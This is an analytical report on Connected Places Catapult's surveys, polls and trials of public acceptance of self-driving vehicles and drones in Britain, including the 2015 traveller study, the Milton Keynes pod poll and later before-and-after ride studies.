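# Connected Places Catapult's research on public acceptance of self-driving vehicles and drones

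## The Catapult and why it studies public acceptance

Connected Places Catapult is a British not-for-profit innovation centre for transport and cities. It helps companies develop and sell new technology, and runs programmes for government, including the Department for Transport. Since 2015, the Catapult and its forerunner, the Transport Systems Catapult, have also studied what the public thinks of drones and self-driving vehicles (those that can drive themselves for at least part of a journey), while helping to bring both technologies into use. Their research includes a survey of 10,000 travellers, a poll about two-seat pods in Milton Keynes, a year-long programme on drones and a consultation on a drone corridor. How reliable the findings are depends on what the researchers measured, how they measured it and what the funder hoped to achieve.

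### A publicly backed innovation centre

Britain has nine Catapults, each serving one sector or technology, such as gene therapy or offshore wind. They originated in a 2010 review by the entrepreneur Hermann Hauser, who compared technology centres in twelve countries and recommended that the UK fund its own in fields where it stood to gain substantially. The government launched the network the following year. The *Catapult Network Review* (2021), published by BEIS, then the business department, defined Catapults as independent organisations that supply expertise, facilities and partnerships that the market does not provide because of cost or commercial risk. Since 2018 their objectives have included taking "an active role in removing industry-wide barriers to innovation and commercialisation". If people refuse to ride in self-driving vehicles or object to drones overhead, that is plausibly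 one of those barriers.

Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, oversees the Catapults and distributes their core funding. Under a formula borrowed from Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, a Catapult should get a third of its income from core government grants, a third from collaborative research and a third from commercial work. In 2019/20, Connected Places Catapult relied more on government grants and less on commercial work than the formula intends. BEIS put its income at £29.9 million, of which £20.1 million was core grant, £7.1 million commercial and £2.7 million collaborative research.

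The Future Cities Catapult dates from June 2013 and the Transport Systems Catapult from August 2013. In November 2018, TransportXtra's *Transport and Cities Catapults to merge* (2018) reported that the two would combine under an agreement that secured a new five-year funding deal, with more than 200 staff and centres in Milton Keynes and London. The merged body, Connected Places Catapult, began on 1 April 2019, according to *Connected Places Catapult Launched* (2019), a notice from OASC, a smart-cities network that Future Cities had helped to found. The official reviews of the Catapult network also give April 2019.

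Government support has since grown. DSIT, the science department, took over responsibility for the network, and its *2023 Update to the ‘Catapult Network Review’* (2023) records £1.6 billion of core funding for all nine Catapults from April 2023 to March 2028, up from £1.2 billion in the previous five years. The Department for Transport also provides programme funding, and Connected Places Catapult counts more than 100 joint projects with the department. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, estimated in *Innovation in transport* (2026) that the department would spend about £1.1 billion on innovation between 2022-23 and 2029-30, about 72% of it through Innovate UK and the Catapult combined.

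That share overstates the Catapult's role in this report's subjects. One programme to cut shipping emissions, which the two partners deliver with a research council, accounts for £674 million of the total. The National Audit Office lists the department's £52 million of research on connected and self-driving vehicles as delivered through direct contracts with suppliers rather than through either partner.

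### Pods on pavements, drones overhead

The Transport Systems Catapult ran LUTZ Pathfinder, a project to test electric two-seat pods in pedestrian areas of Milton Keynes. According to *39% of UK transport users would consider using a driverless car*, a news item from the Chartered Institute of Logistics and Transport, CILT(UK), the plan was to run three pods in the city centre and judge whether they were technically and socially feasible. The drone work began in 2018 with the Drone Pathfinder Catalyst Programme, which the Catapult led for the Department for Transport. Connected Places Catapult's *Department for Transport’s Drone Pathfinder Catalyst programme leaves promising legacy* describes its work with Network Rail on keeping staff off the tracks, with Yorkshire Housing on building maintenance and with Buxton Mountain Rescue on searches in bad weather. Other projects, described alongside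 Connected Places Catapult's *Positioning, Navigation, and Timing*, include medical deliveries across Scotland and flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in which the operator cannot see the drone. Much of this work takes place among people who have not asked for it, such as shoppers in Milton Keynes who would meet the pods on foot and the many residents whose gardens a medical drone may cross on its way to a clinic.

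### What "acceptance" can mean

Researchers use "public acceptance" for several different things, and a figure for one of them says little about the others.

The simplest measure is awareness, which is whether the respondent has heard of the technology. The polling company YouGov found in its *Future Flight Survey 2024 Report* (2024) that the vast majority of the UK public had heard of drones that carry no passengers, but far fewer had heard of the electric aircraft often called air taxis. When awareness is low, people's other opinions about a technology may be reactions to the questionnaire's one-line description.

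People can feel comfortable or uncomfortable with a product without using it. For a poll covered in Autocar's *Survey finds majority of UK drivers not ready for driverless cars*, YouGov asked how comfortable people were with "the idea of driverless cars" on British motorways. Respondents could have imagined riding in a driverless car or travelling alongside one.

Trust is a judgement that a system will perform, which is different from willingness to use it. The two differ more than one might expect. Huseyin (2025), in *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows*, reported a survey of more than 1,000 drivers by the data firm Consumer Intelligence. Of these, 73% would trust their own judgement over the car's systems, but only 54% said they would not use a fully self-driving car. So at least 19% trusted themselves more than the car and still did not rule out using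 it. Stated willingness is also only people's forecast of their own behaviour, often for a product they have never seen.

Tolerance of use by others is different again. For the Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), YouGov asked Londoners separately whether they supported the introduction of self-driving passenger vehicles and whether they were likely to use them. In each case 29% said yes, but they were not necessarily the same people. Someone who enjoys driving may be content for others to take driverless taxis, and someone likely to use one may still oppose adding more traffic to the city.

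For a car or a taxi, willingness to use is a fairly good measure of public acceptance, because people who dislike the product can decline to buy it. Bystanders can't opt out of a pod that carries two people at most and may pass dozens on the same stretch of paving, or a parcel drone that serves one household and is audible to a whole street. They can only put up with it or complain to a council, a regulator or a Member of Parliament. Even if most customers say they would use a service, a fairly small group of determined objectors along its route could make it hard to run. Tolerance also varies with the setting and the use case (the machine's purpose). It matters much less for a drone inspecting a remote power line than for one delivering takeaways to a housing estate, and an overall figure for "drones" combines the two.

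The Catapult's own emphasis has shifted from customers towards the wider public. The stated premise of the Transport Systems Catapult's *Traveller Needs and UK Capability Study* (2015) was that "there needs to be an end user willing to pay". The later drone research examined acceptance of more drones in UK airspace, and most people under that airspace will not be customers of any given flight.

### How researchers find out

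A representative survey uses a sample chosen, or adjusted afterwards, to resemble the whole population. The adjustment is called weighting. If a group makes up 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, each of its members counts double. A larger sample reduces chance error. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives a certain answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With an even split, that is about 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 respondents and about 1 point for 10,000. A very large sample can also be divided into groups that are still big enough to analyse. Five groups of 2,000 have margins of roughly 2 points each, which matters for the 2015 study because it sorted the population into five traveller segments by habits, circumstances and attitudes. These margins are a best case because online panels are not random samples, and adding respondents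 does not correct the bias from a leading question.

The 2015 study also used conjoint analysis, which infers how much people value features from the choices they make. Respondents choose repeatedly between bundles of features, for instance a slower, cheaper journey with a human driver and a faster, more expensive one without. The analyst gives each feature a score, adds up the scores for each bundle and adjusts the feature scores until the totals best predict respondents' choices. In an invented example, if being able to work on the way adds 0.6 to a journey's score and each extra pound of fare subtracts 0.2, being able to work is worth 0.6 ÷ 0.2, or £3, to a typical respondent. Unlike a simple "would you like...?" question, this makes respondents trade one thing for another, as they would in a shop. But the choices are still hypothetical, and the results cannot reveal concerns that the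 designers left out of the bundles, such as privacy or noise.

An opinion poll is a short survey, usually on one topic and often for a client who wants a publishable answer quickly. A poll can be sound, but its weak point is that the headline may not match the question. For example, YouGov asked about comfort with an idea, but the standfirst of the Autocar article referred to drivers who would not be comfortable "sharing the roads" with driverless vehicles.

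Deliberative research studies fewer people in more depth. Participants receive information and discuss it with one another before giving their views. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) used this method to explore how people understand "careful and competent" driving, the legal benchmark for self-driving vehicles, because tick-box questions would be hard to use for this. For its *Future Flight Challenge Mini Public Dialogue Report* (2022), the research company Ipsos convened 72 people to discuss drones, air taxis and small low-emission planes. The value of such research lies in the reasons people give and the conditions they attach, since a single participant in a group of that size makes up 1.4% of the total.

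A further difficulty with deliberation, which bears directly on the Catapult, is that someone has to choose the information participants receive. An organiser may want to learn what people conclude once they understand the subject, or which facts and phrases make them more favourable to it. The second aim is closer to testing an advertisement, though the sessions can look much alike.

Stakeholder engagement means talking to organisations and groups with a stake in a project. In July 2023 the Catapult hosted workshops for InDePTH, a project using drones to inspect ports and highways, where officials, regulators and companies discussed commercial opportunities and obstacles. Such workshops are useful for planning but don't measure public opinion. A public consultation falls between stakeholder engagement and opinion research, because anyone may be able to answer but the respondents select themselves.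 It is a good way to bring out objections, though it gives a poor indication of how common they are.

### A promoter that also does research

The 2015 study opens with the Transport Systems Catapult's aim to "drive UK global leadership in Intelligent Mobility", its term for smarter and more efficient movement of people and goods. At its launch in 2019, the merged body promised to grow British businesses. Innovate UK and the government judge it against these aims. DSIT lists six measures common to all Catapults, including the funding, staff numbers and turnover of small firms. None of the six concerns public opinion, though each Catapult also has its own measures. The headline figures in Connected Places Catapult's *Annual Impact Report* (2025) are £59.3 million of funding secured by the small firms it supported, 673 industry partnerships and 111 technologies moved towards the market.

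This role helps the Catapult's research. Because it runs trials, it can question people who have lived near pods or worked with drones, and it can show their answers to engineers and ministers. It also has some reason to want accurate findings, since a company that builds a service on flattering market research will lose money when customers stay away.

The Catapult has just as real an interest in good news. Innovate UK and two government departments funded the traveller study, and its supporters included BMW, Ford, Jaguar Land Rover and Nissan. The consultancy Corporate Value Associates wrote it before the Catapult revised it. Connected Places Catapult claims that LUTZ Pathfinder brought publicity that would have cost £110 million as advertising, along with £435 million of additional investment. A favourable poll helps to generate that kind of coverage. The drone research was explicitly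 meant to increase acceptance from the start. TransportXtra's *Perception of drones explored* (2021) quotes the purpose of the £160,000 study, which was to "understand how to maximise acceptance", and Connected Places Catapult's *Public perception of drones* describes the intended product as a communications framework to "drive public acceptance". The Catapult later turned the research into advice for businesses in *Drones for Good Top 10 tips for SMEs* (2022).

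This is more likely to have affected the choice of questions than the results. It is not evidence that anyone altered a result, and outside firms did much of the fieldwork. Researchers who set out to maximise acceptance will treat an objection as a barrier to overcome, and may spend little time on whether it is right or whether some uses should not go ahead at all.

### The main studies

The Catapult does not appear to have published a study of trust in self-driving vehicles, or of their accessibility, between 2023 and 2026. Others have worked on both. The Department for Transport's safety research is one case, and TRL's *New Report Urges Action to Ensure Disabled People Benefit from Automated Transport* presents another, a study by the transport research company TRL and the disability research body RiDC. The Catapults' own main studies are these:

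- **October 2015:** *Traveller Needs and UK Capability Study*, a survey of 10,000 people with expert and company interviews.
- **January 2016:** a YouGov poll on the LUTZ Pathfinder pods, in Milton Keynes and across the UK, which CILT(UK)'s *Strong support for self-driving vehicles in town hosting ‘pod’ trials* (2016) reported.
- **2021:** a twelve-month deliberative programme on drones with the research firm Trinity McQueen, under the Drone Pathfinder Catalyst Programme.
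- **Project Skyway, which the Catapult presented at a webinar in December 2024:** a consultation on a corridor for BVLOS drone flights.

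## What the Catapult's surveys found about self-driving vehicles

Between October 2015 and January 2016, the Transport Systems Catapult released two sets of figures on self-driving vehicles. In a large study of British travel, 39% of people said they would consider using a driverless car. In a poll on the Milton Keynes pods, 61% of the town's adults were interested in using one, compared with 38% of adults across the UK. All three percentages measure interest in using a vehicle. Neither release included a figure for how many people would accept other people's vehicles around them, although the pods were to run among pedestrians.

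### A study of journeys

The Transport Systems Catapult's *Traveller Needs* (2015) was mainly about the ordinary journeys people already made. Innovate UK, the Department for Transport and the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills funded the work, which ran from February to July 2015. The consultancy Corporate Value Associates (CVA) designed the method, ran the research, drew up the conclusions and drafted the text. The four carmakers that supported the study sat on its industry review group with the engineering firms Arup and MIRA and three other Catapults. Staff from Ford, Jaguar Land Rover and Nissan were also on the expert panel that checked the work.

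The questionnaire went to 10,000 people online and 100 offline. Respondents filled in a journey diary, and the researchers picked one journey from it at random. Random selection matters because respondents choosing for themselves would tend to describe a memorable journey, such as a disastrous one. CVA then weighted the answers to match the National Travel Survey, the government's regular survey of how people travel.

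Respondents also did a conjoint exercise, in which they traded off factors such as cost, journey time, comfort, privacy and the chance to work on the way. The exercise was adaptive, so their earlier answers shaped the choices they were given later. CVA used it to put a price on better journeys. The 39% seems to have come from a plain question about attitudes rather than from these trade-offs.

### Is 39% a high figure?

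The Transport Systems Catapult called 39% "a very high number for a product that does not yet exist" and put the typical figure at under 15%. The only source for that benchmark is an endnote reading "CVA prior research", with no details of the products CVA had studied or the questions it had asked. Driverless cars were already in the news, whereas few people have heard of most products that do not yet exist. And if CVA had asked whether people would buy something, the figures would naturally be lower, because people can consider a product without being willing to buy it.

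Other British surveys about the same technology make a better comparison, and the Catapult's figure looks ordinary beside one of them. In January 2015, a month before work on the study began, YouGov asked 2,184 adults whether they would travel in a driverless car if they had the chance that day. Osborne Clarke, the law firm that commissioned the poll, reported in its summary, *Driverless cars* (2015), that 46% would and 39% had yet to be convinced.

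A year and a half later, a different question drew much more negative answers. YouGov's *Driverless cars may be the transport of the future* (2016) reported that 53% of people would be afraid to ride in a car that drives itself, while 31% would not. Only 28% felt positive about introducing driverless cars to the UK, and 38% felt negative. Opinion may have cooled, but the wording probably explains much of the difference, because the earlier question appealed to curiosity by offering a ride, while the word "afraid" brings danger to mind. Someone might truthfully say they would be afraid of a driverless car but would consider using one.

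The exact question behind the 39% is uncertain because the study does not include its questionnaire. In the study's summary, these respondents "would consider driverless cars today", but in the press release, which CILT(UK) carried in November 2015, they would consider a self-driving vehicle "if it was available". Respondents could have pictured their own car with a self-driving mode for the motorway, or an empty taxi arriving at the door, which would require much more trust.

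Chance is the smallest problem, since the margin of error on the 39% figure is only about one point. The online sample is a bigger worry, because people who answer online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than people who don't. Weighting to travel patterns would not correct this, since two retired neighbours may make identical trips to the shops but feel quite differently about a driverless car if one answers online surveys and the other has no computer. The 100 offline respondents made up 1% of the total, and a group that small has a margin of error of about 10 points. When the government began tracking attitudes to transport technology in 2017, it chose face-to-face interviews at randomly allocated sampling points, as the Department for Transport's *Transport and Technology* describes. These interviews cost far more per respondent but reach people who are not online.

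The study also contains good evidence that what people say about travel differs from what they do. Some 53% of respondents said they always looked for ways to optimise their journeys, yet people actively weighed up different modes of transport on only 12% of journeys. Progressive Metropolites, the study's name for keen, technology-minded city dwellers, liked the idea of sharing vehicles and wanted to travel more sustainably, but they still used private cars for 48% of their journeys. The Transport Systems Catapult acknowledged that existing sharing schemes had seen little uptake. Since stated interest in sharing vehicles had not led to much use of these schemes, the 39% figure is a doubtful guide to how many people would use driverless cars.

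Steve Yianni, the Transport Systems Catapult's chief executive, said "these figures demonstrate a growing awareness" of the technology's benefits. However, a single survey cannot show growth, and people can consider a driverless car without knowing its benefits.

### Who was willing

CVA sorted the population into five traveller segments by how much, how far and why people travelled, and by the transport choices available to them given their homes, jobs and circumstances. It split one segment, Default Motorists, into two according to how its members felt about driving.

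| Segment | Share of people | Share of journeys | Description | Result on automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Metropolites | 14% | 16% | Frequent travellers in big cities, often young professionals | About two thirds would consider a driverless car |
| Default Motorists: Car Dependents | 17% | 24% | Frequent drivers who see the car as a practical necessity | 42% would consider a self-driving vehicle |
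| Default Motorists: Petrol Heads | 9% | 13% | Frequent drivers who enjoy driving | 25% excited by technologies such as driverless cars |
| Local Drivers | 24% | 19% | Mainly older people making short trips by car | No separate figure |
| Dependent Passengers | 21% | 18% | Young, elderly and disabled people who rely on others for transport | 51% happy to use increasingly automated services |
| Urban Riders | 15% | 10% | City residents who travel little, mostly on foot or by bus | No separate figure |

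The figures in the last column can't be read as a ranking because they answer three different questions. A Petrol Head might find driverless cars dull and still consider using one. "Increasingly automated services" is a broader category that could include ticket machines. Across all respondents, 55% were happy with such services, 16 points more than would consider a driverless car. The 51% among Dependent Passengers therefore doesn't mean that half of them would ride in one. Their slightly below-average figure also fits poorly with a common argument for the technology. Three quarters of this segment had no driving licence, and the Transport Systems Catapult saw driverless transport as a way to give them more independence.

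The press release gave a more exact figure of 62% for "young professionals living in cities", apparently the Progressive Metropolites. With it, one can work out how much of the 39% came from the two groups with the clearest interest:

- Progressive Metropolites: 14% of people × 62% willing = 8.7 points
- Car Dependents: 17% of people × 42% willing = 7.1 points

Together the two groups accounted for about 16 of the 39 percentage points. The other 23 came from the remaining 69% of the population, about a third of whom (23 ÷ 69) would consider a driverless car. Interest was strongest among young city professionals, but more than half of the willing people were outside the two groups that the study presented as the natural market.

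The Transport Systems Catapult called Car Dependents' 42% "a clear opportunity" for carmakers, but by the same calculation it is only three points above the national average. The group is commercially attractive more because of how much they drive. They account for nearly a quarter of all journeys, and 80% of them use their car every day. Outside the Catapult's work, a survey of UK motorists by the London School of Economics and the tyre maker Goodyear gives some support to the idea that people who dislike driving will be more willing to let a vehicle drive itself. TransportXtra reported that people who found driving stressful but felt confident about technology were more comfortable than average with self-driving vehicles. Disliking driving may not be enough without that confidence.

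The segments probably differ by age as well. Some 57% of Progressive Metropolites were 35 or under, and 70% of Local Drivers were 55 or over. A decade later, the polling company Opinium found a similar divide when it surveyed 2,050 UK adults. Highways News' *One in three Britons see no benefit to autonomous cars* reports that 18% of people aged 18 to 34 saw no benefits, compared with 50% of those 65 and over.

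### What travellers might pay

The Transport Systems Catapult used the conjoint results in estimating £56 billion of possible revenue from new kinds of transport. The total combines extra money that travellers said they would pay for a better journey with money they already spend that might move to a new provider. The £8.4 billion for Progressive Metropolites is existing spending. It is roughly what those who would give up their cars spend on driving them, at £5.40 a journey for 1.6 billion journeys a year. A new service would collect all of it only if every one of those people did give up their car. The Catapult said its estimates were "not predictions".

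Improvements to private cars, including self-driving features, account for £0.5 billion a year, less than 1% of the total. This figure covers only sales to Default Motorists, at the rate they normally replace their cars. It excludes every other segment and all driverless taxis, so it doesn't measure the value of self-driving vehicles as a whole. Some of the other sums depend partly on the technology. Drivers valued avoiding stop-start traffic at 23p a journey, or £0.9 billion over 3.8 billion journeys. The Catapult thought that connected self-driving cars might one day make this possible, but conceded that drivers could pay for a smoother journey only on toll roads. Dependent Passengers said they would pay an average of £3.03 to travel independently on journeys they currently made for free. That was probably less than a normal taxi fare, so the service would have to be cheap.

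Although the 39% figure became prominent, the Transport Systems Catapult wrote that automation on its own "only brings limited traveller and transport systems benefits". It expected the large gains to come when people shared the vehicles, because a taxi with no driver to pay could be cheap enough to replace a private car. But people who would consider a driverless car would not necessarily share one. Only 32% of respondents would share their possessions with others for money, and Petrol Heads had little interest in sharing schemes of any kind.

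### The Milton Keynes pod poll

In January 2016 the Transport Systems Catapult published a YouGov poll about the LUTZ Pathfinder pods. CILT(UK) reported that 61% of adults in Milton Keynes and 38% in the UK as a whole were interested in using one for "short hop" journeys. In Milton Keynes, 78% had heard of the project, compared with 23% nationally. Among people in the national survey who had heard of it, 48% were interested in using a pod.

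The national figure is almost the same as the 39% in the earlier study, but this is probably a coincidence. A two-seat pod for short trips around a pedestrian area is much easier to accept than a driverless car on a main road, and "interested in using" expresses less commitment than "would use".

CILT(UK), Highways Magazine and Bdaily's *RDM boss welcomes positive ‘appetite’ for LUTZ* (2016) all carried versions of the announcement, but none gives the number of people polled or the wording of the questions. The sample size matters most for Milton Keynes, where the margin of error on the 61% figure would be about 7 points if YouGov polled 200 people and about 4 if it polled 500. Either way, the town was clearly keener than the country as a whole. Without the wording, readers can't tell whether respondents first read a description of the pods, or how favourable it was.

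YouGov also asked open-ended questions about people's concerns and what would make them more likely to use a self-driving vehicle. Safety was the main concern in both surveys, followed by malfunctions and breakdowns, and the strongest inducements were low cost and proven safety. Open questions let people raise things the researchers had not thought of. The University of Cambridge's *Britain and self-driving vehicles* covers a survey from later in 2016 on what might make people more likely to use the technology. The answers shown in its chart are control over the route, Wi-Fi, infotainment, interactive screens and "nothing". The first two came top, while one in three people gave no sign that anything would change their minds. If those were the only options, respondents could not say that they were waiting for proof of safety.

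### Does familiarity bring acceptance?

According to the announcement, the gap between 48% and 38% suggested "that familiarity with the trials is helping to improve public attitudes". David Keene, chairman of RDM Group, which built the pods, drew the same conclusion, telling Bdaily that the Catapult's work in raising the project's profile "appears to be paying dividends". If so, an organisation running public trials could use publicity to win people over.

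The 38% includes people who had heard of the project, so comparing it with the 48% understates the gap between those who had heard of it and those who had not. If 23% had heard of it and 48% of them were interested, they contributed 11 of the 38 points (0.23 × 48). The other 27 points came from the remaining 77%, so about 35% of that group were interested. A 13-point difference is too big to attribute to chance in a national poll of the usual 1,000 or 2,000 people.

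It could still arise even if the publicity didn't change anyone's mind. People who like new technology read about it, so they are more likely to notice a story about pods. Suppose that 38% of the population were interested in pods all along, and that 29% of them had heard of the project, compared with 19% of everybody else. Total awareness would then be 23%, and 48% of those who had heard of the project would be interested, as YouGov found. Enthusiasts would only need to be about one and a half times as likely as other people to notice the project, which is easy to believe.

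Milton Keynes looks like stronger evidence, because few people can have moved there for the pods and most residents had heard of them. But awareness alone does not explain the town's result either. If residents who had heard of the project and those who had not were each as interested as the same groups nationally, the town's figure would have been 0.78 × 48 + 0.22 × 35, or about 45%. It was 61%, so something else was responsible for the remaining 16 points. Local coverage may have been fuller and more persuasive than a passing mention in the national news, which would favour the Catapult's explanation. Residents may also have felt some pride in the project, or had more use for the pods, which were going to run in their own town centre. People elsewhere had little prospect of using them.

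"Familiarity" is also hard to measure with survey questions. Moran's *I have been in a driverless car probably* (2026) reports that 11.5% of 1,000 UK residents said in March 2026 that they had ridden in a self-driving vehicle. Some may have done so abroad or in a trial, but that share is high for a country without a commercial service, and others may have been thinking of a car with cruise control. Asking whether people have "heard something" about a pod project is an even vaguer measure.

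More recent polling gives little reason to think that awareness is enough for public acceptance. By March 2026, as driverless taxi companies prepared to start services in London, BMG Research found that most people knew about such taxis and remained cautious, according to Highways News' *Britons ‘cautious but curious’ about driverless taxis* (2026). Two months earlier, only 23% of the 5,168 British adults who answered YouGov's *And if they were allowed on British roads, how willing or unwilling* (2026) said they were willing to be a passenger in a car with no human driver on board. This question is blunter than the one in 2015, so the two results do not prove that willingness has fallen, but they make it hard to argue that a decade of publicity has increased it much.

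Riding in a self-driving vehicle may well change people's minds more than hearing about one. To find out, researchers need to question the same people before and after they experience the technology, ideally alongside a similar group who never do. The 2016 poll came too early for such a comparison. The pods were still under manual control while they learned the town's layout, and a public demonstration was planned for later that year, so most residents who knew about them can only have known of them from the news. The government's *Great self driving exploration* later examined how taking part in a trial affected people's views.

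## Trials, public dialogues and the use of the findings in policy

The public demonstration in Milton Keynes in October 2016 gave the Transport Systems Catapult its first chance to watch pedestrians encounter a self-driving vehicle, but it produced little usable evidence about public acceptance. Later trials, in which researchers questioned passengers before and after a ride, are more informative, as are two studies by the Department for Transport. They suggest that a ride makes people more comfortable with self-driving vehicles, at least when a member of staff rides with them.

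### Five days in Milton Keynes

Oxbotica, an Oxford University spin-out, developed the three LUTZ Pathfinder pods. TransportXtra reported that the pods drove around the town centre for five days at up to 15mph. Transport Network's *TSC trials self-driving pods in pedestrian areas in UK first* places them near the railway station and in the business district. According to bodyshop Magazine's *Autonomous pods hit public streets* (2016), a pod followed a circular route that the team had mapped beforehand, and braked when its sensors detected something ahead. A trained engineer stayed on board to take over if necessary and to reassure the public, according to *LUTZ Pathfinder Project*, a summary by the Hungarian planning institute Lechner Központ.

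Some press reports gave the wrong number of pods for the LUTZ Pathfinder trial. Autocar's *UK driverless pod trial is first in public space* gave 40, the number planned for UK Autodrive, a larger project in Milton Keynes and Coventry. The Catapult had described LUTZ Pathfinder as a three-pod trial well before it began, in the notice for a March 2015 talk, Talks.cam's *Driverless Pods on pavements* (2015).

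Neil Fulton, the Catapult's programme director, told TransportXtra in 2017 that he had expected negative feedback and some scepticism about safety. "But public acceptance of the technology has really surprised me," he said. His surprise is some evidence of acceptance, because he was expecting complaints and would probably have noticed widespread hostility over five days. However, he was running the programme and gave no figures. Pedestrians who dislike a pod are more likely to walk round it than to complain to the director. People who enjoy seeing a pod once may also feel differently if it regularly gets in their way.

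The demonstration was a good chance to measure tolerance, which the Catapult's surveys had left out. Interviewers could have asked every tenth passer-by whether they would accept having the pods there permanently.

### Experiments that can fail

A year earlier, in its traveller study, the Transport Systems Catapult (2015) had recommended experiments, in which developers try out a prototype on real users to test a hypothesis that may be false. It contrasted these with pilots and technical demonstrations, where the people in charge expect success. It also wanted funders to judge experiments by what the team learned, whereas traditional funding rewards a team for carrying out its plan.

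Sarah Sharples, a professor of human factors at the University of Nottingham and a non-executive director of the Catapult, told a parliamentary inquiry about a study by her colleague Gary Burnett (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2016). Burnett had asked a small group of people to "commute" in a driving simulator for five days, with the car apparently driving itself. They soon trusted it enough to read emails and adjust their seats to watch films. On the fourth day, the car suddenly asked them to take over. They panicked a little and grabbed the wheel, without time to take off their reading glasses. The researchers learned from how badly the handover went.

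LUTZ Pathfinder was closer to a demonstration. Simon White, the Catapult's communications manager, told bodyshop Magazine that the task was to design a system "that we could prove can work in public". Moran (2016) reported in *Self-driving vehicles trialled in UK public space for first time* that the event also marked the end of the project. The team therefore had no later stage in which to act on what went wrong. However, work on the pods had begun in 2014, before the Catapult published its advice, and the team had to show that a pod could avoid pedestrians before it could sensibly study who would use one.

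UK Autodrive had longer to apply the advice. It ran from October 2015, the month the traveller study came out, to October 2018, and ended with "a final public demonstration" (Arup, *UK Autodrive CAV*). Highways Magazine reported that up to 15 pods took part in Milton Keynes, far fewer than the planned 40. It is unclear how much residents used them for their own journeys. ITS International (2018) reported that the pod maker Aurrigo had made 15 available to residents, but Traffic Technology Today described a residents' service as still to come.

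The partners mostly described the result as a success. The project director, Tim Armitage of the engineering firm Arup, said in Traffic Technology Today that it "was delivered on time and on budget", which measures how well a plan was carried out. Miles Garner of Aurrigo said the trial had "proved" the technology. Other parts of the project were more like experiments. The partners tested connected cars in trials of increasing complexity and, according to the law firm Gowling WLG, judged emergency vehicle warnings and collaborative parking to be among the most useful features. They also studied insurance, cyber-security and public acceptance. On the whole, UK Autodrive followed the Catapult's advice in its research and in some of the car trials, but much less clearly with the pods.

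### The Cambridge survey

The University of Cambridge conducted UK Autodrive's survey of public attitudes. Highways Magazine lists the Catapult among 15 partners in the project, so the survey should not count as one of the Catapult's own studies. More than 3,000 people across the UK took part in autumn 2016, and over half (about 1,700) said they would use a self-driving vehicle.

That is higher than the 39% in the Catapult's traveller study, but the questions were different and the Cambridge answers do not show when people would start using the vehicles. When the researchers asked about new technologies in general, most people in every age group preferred to wait until a product was mainstream and its price had fallen. Many of the 1,700 may therefore have meant that they would use a self-driving vehicle eventually, so their answers are of little use to a company planning its first year of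 business.

The Cambridge researchers also found only a very small relationship between how much people enjoyed their current travel and how likely they were to use a self-driving car. This casts some doubt on whether the traveller study's division of frequent drivers into those who enjoy driving and those who see it as a chore helps predict who will use self-driving cars, though the distinction may matter for selling cars.

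### What changes after a ride

Project Endeavour, a government-funded trial in London in 2021, surveyed members of the public online before and after they rode in a self-driving car on busy streets in Greenwich. The Milton Keynes demonstration could have done the same. Houghton reports in *Is the public ready for self-driving cars?* that the share who thought self-driving cars were safe rose from 68.3% to 83.6%, and the share who found them trustworthy from 71.3% to 87.2%.

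If the same people answered both surveys and none became less convinced, nearly half of those who had not thought the cars were safe changed their minds (15.3 ÷ 31.7). This before-and-after comparison is better evidence than the Catapult's 2016 poll about the pods.

The trial participants were still an unusual group, because they had volunteered. In a national survey for the same project, only 29.9% of people expected self-driving vehicles to be safer than traditional ones, and 44.2% disagreed. The wording explains some of the gap between the two groups, since a person can think a self-driving car is safe without thinking it safer than a traditional one. But people who are frightened of driverless cars rarely sign up to ride in one, and volunteers may be easier to persuade. Houghton thinks it plausible that trials could convince the undecided quarter of the public, though those people would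 first have to agree to a ride.

Two trained staff also sat in each car and answered passengers' questions. Some passengers may have been polite about the journey because the staff had just explained it to them. Staff can also affect whether people are willing to travel. Before a trial at the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham, researchers asked 922 travellers there whether they would ride in a self-driving shuttle. 95% said they would with both a driver and a steward on board, 87% with only a driver, 65% with only a steward and 31% with no staff.

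These results, published in May 2026, reflect what people at one venue said they would be willing to do, but the 64-point drop is far larger than the change among Project Endeavour's riders. It also makes every British trial described here harder to interpret. The engineer in a LUTZ pod was there partly to reassure people, and evidently such reassurance works. A favourable reaction to a supervised vehicle is therefore weak evidence of how people would react to one with no staff on board, which operators need in order to save on wages.

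### How the Catapult's work reached government

Two officials from the Department for Transport and two from the business department sat on the steering board of the Catapult's traveller study. So the government knew about the study from the beginning, but it is harder to show that the findings changed anything.

The clearest link to policy is *Planning and Preparing for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2016), which the Transport Systems Catapult wrote for the Department for Transport. The Catapult invited nearly 100 people to take part, interviewed 25 experts from industry, universities and public authorities, and reviewed more than 100 documents. It asked what the public sector could do over the next five years to "accelerate and realise the benefits" of the technology. In asking this, the Catapult assumed that faster was better. The experts named user acceptance as a barrier, along with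 bad weather, legal liability and the lack of good ways to measure safety. The Catapult suggested that promoting automated public transport could increase public awareness and acceptability. The report is good evidence that the department sought the Catapult's advice, but not that the Catapult's surveys of travellers shaped policy.

Findings from the pods reached Parliament within weeks. In November 2016 Sharples told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that early data from the demonstration were "very positive", including on public attitudes, but she gave no figures. Lord Hennessy replied that he imagined the participants as "nice, herbivorous types; they are not boy racers", pointing to the problem that volunteers may not represent the wider public. Sharples agreed that some people love their cars, but argued that people adapt quickly to new technology, as they had to satellite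 navigation.

The department later said it had commissioned its 2019 dialogue on public attitudes because of a study of social and behavioural questions that the government had commissioned in 2016. For the research on attitudes it commissioned for its 2023 study, it cited deliberative research from 2021 by the consultancy Thinks Insight & Strategy. The Catapult's surveys may have helped to put the subject on the agenda, but the department did not cite them as the basis for either project.

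### The 2019 public dialogue

The Department for Transport and Sciencewise, a government-backed programme for public dialogue on science, hired the consultancy Traverse to run the first study with researchers from University College London. More than 150 people in five places, including Milton Keynes, each attended three workshops between October and December 2018 (McCool, 2019, *CAV public acceptability dialogue*). Participants questioned specialists and policymakers, and in three of the places some tried a simulator, a pod or a highly automated car. The department published the results in October 2019 and later added an independent evaluation (Department for Transport, 2019, *Public attitudes towards self-driving vehicles*).

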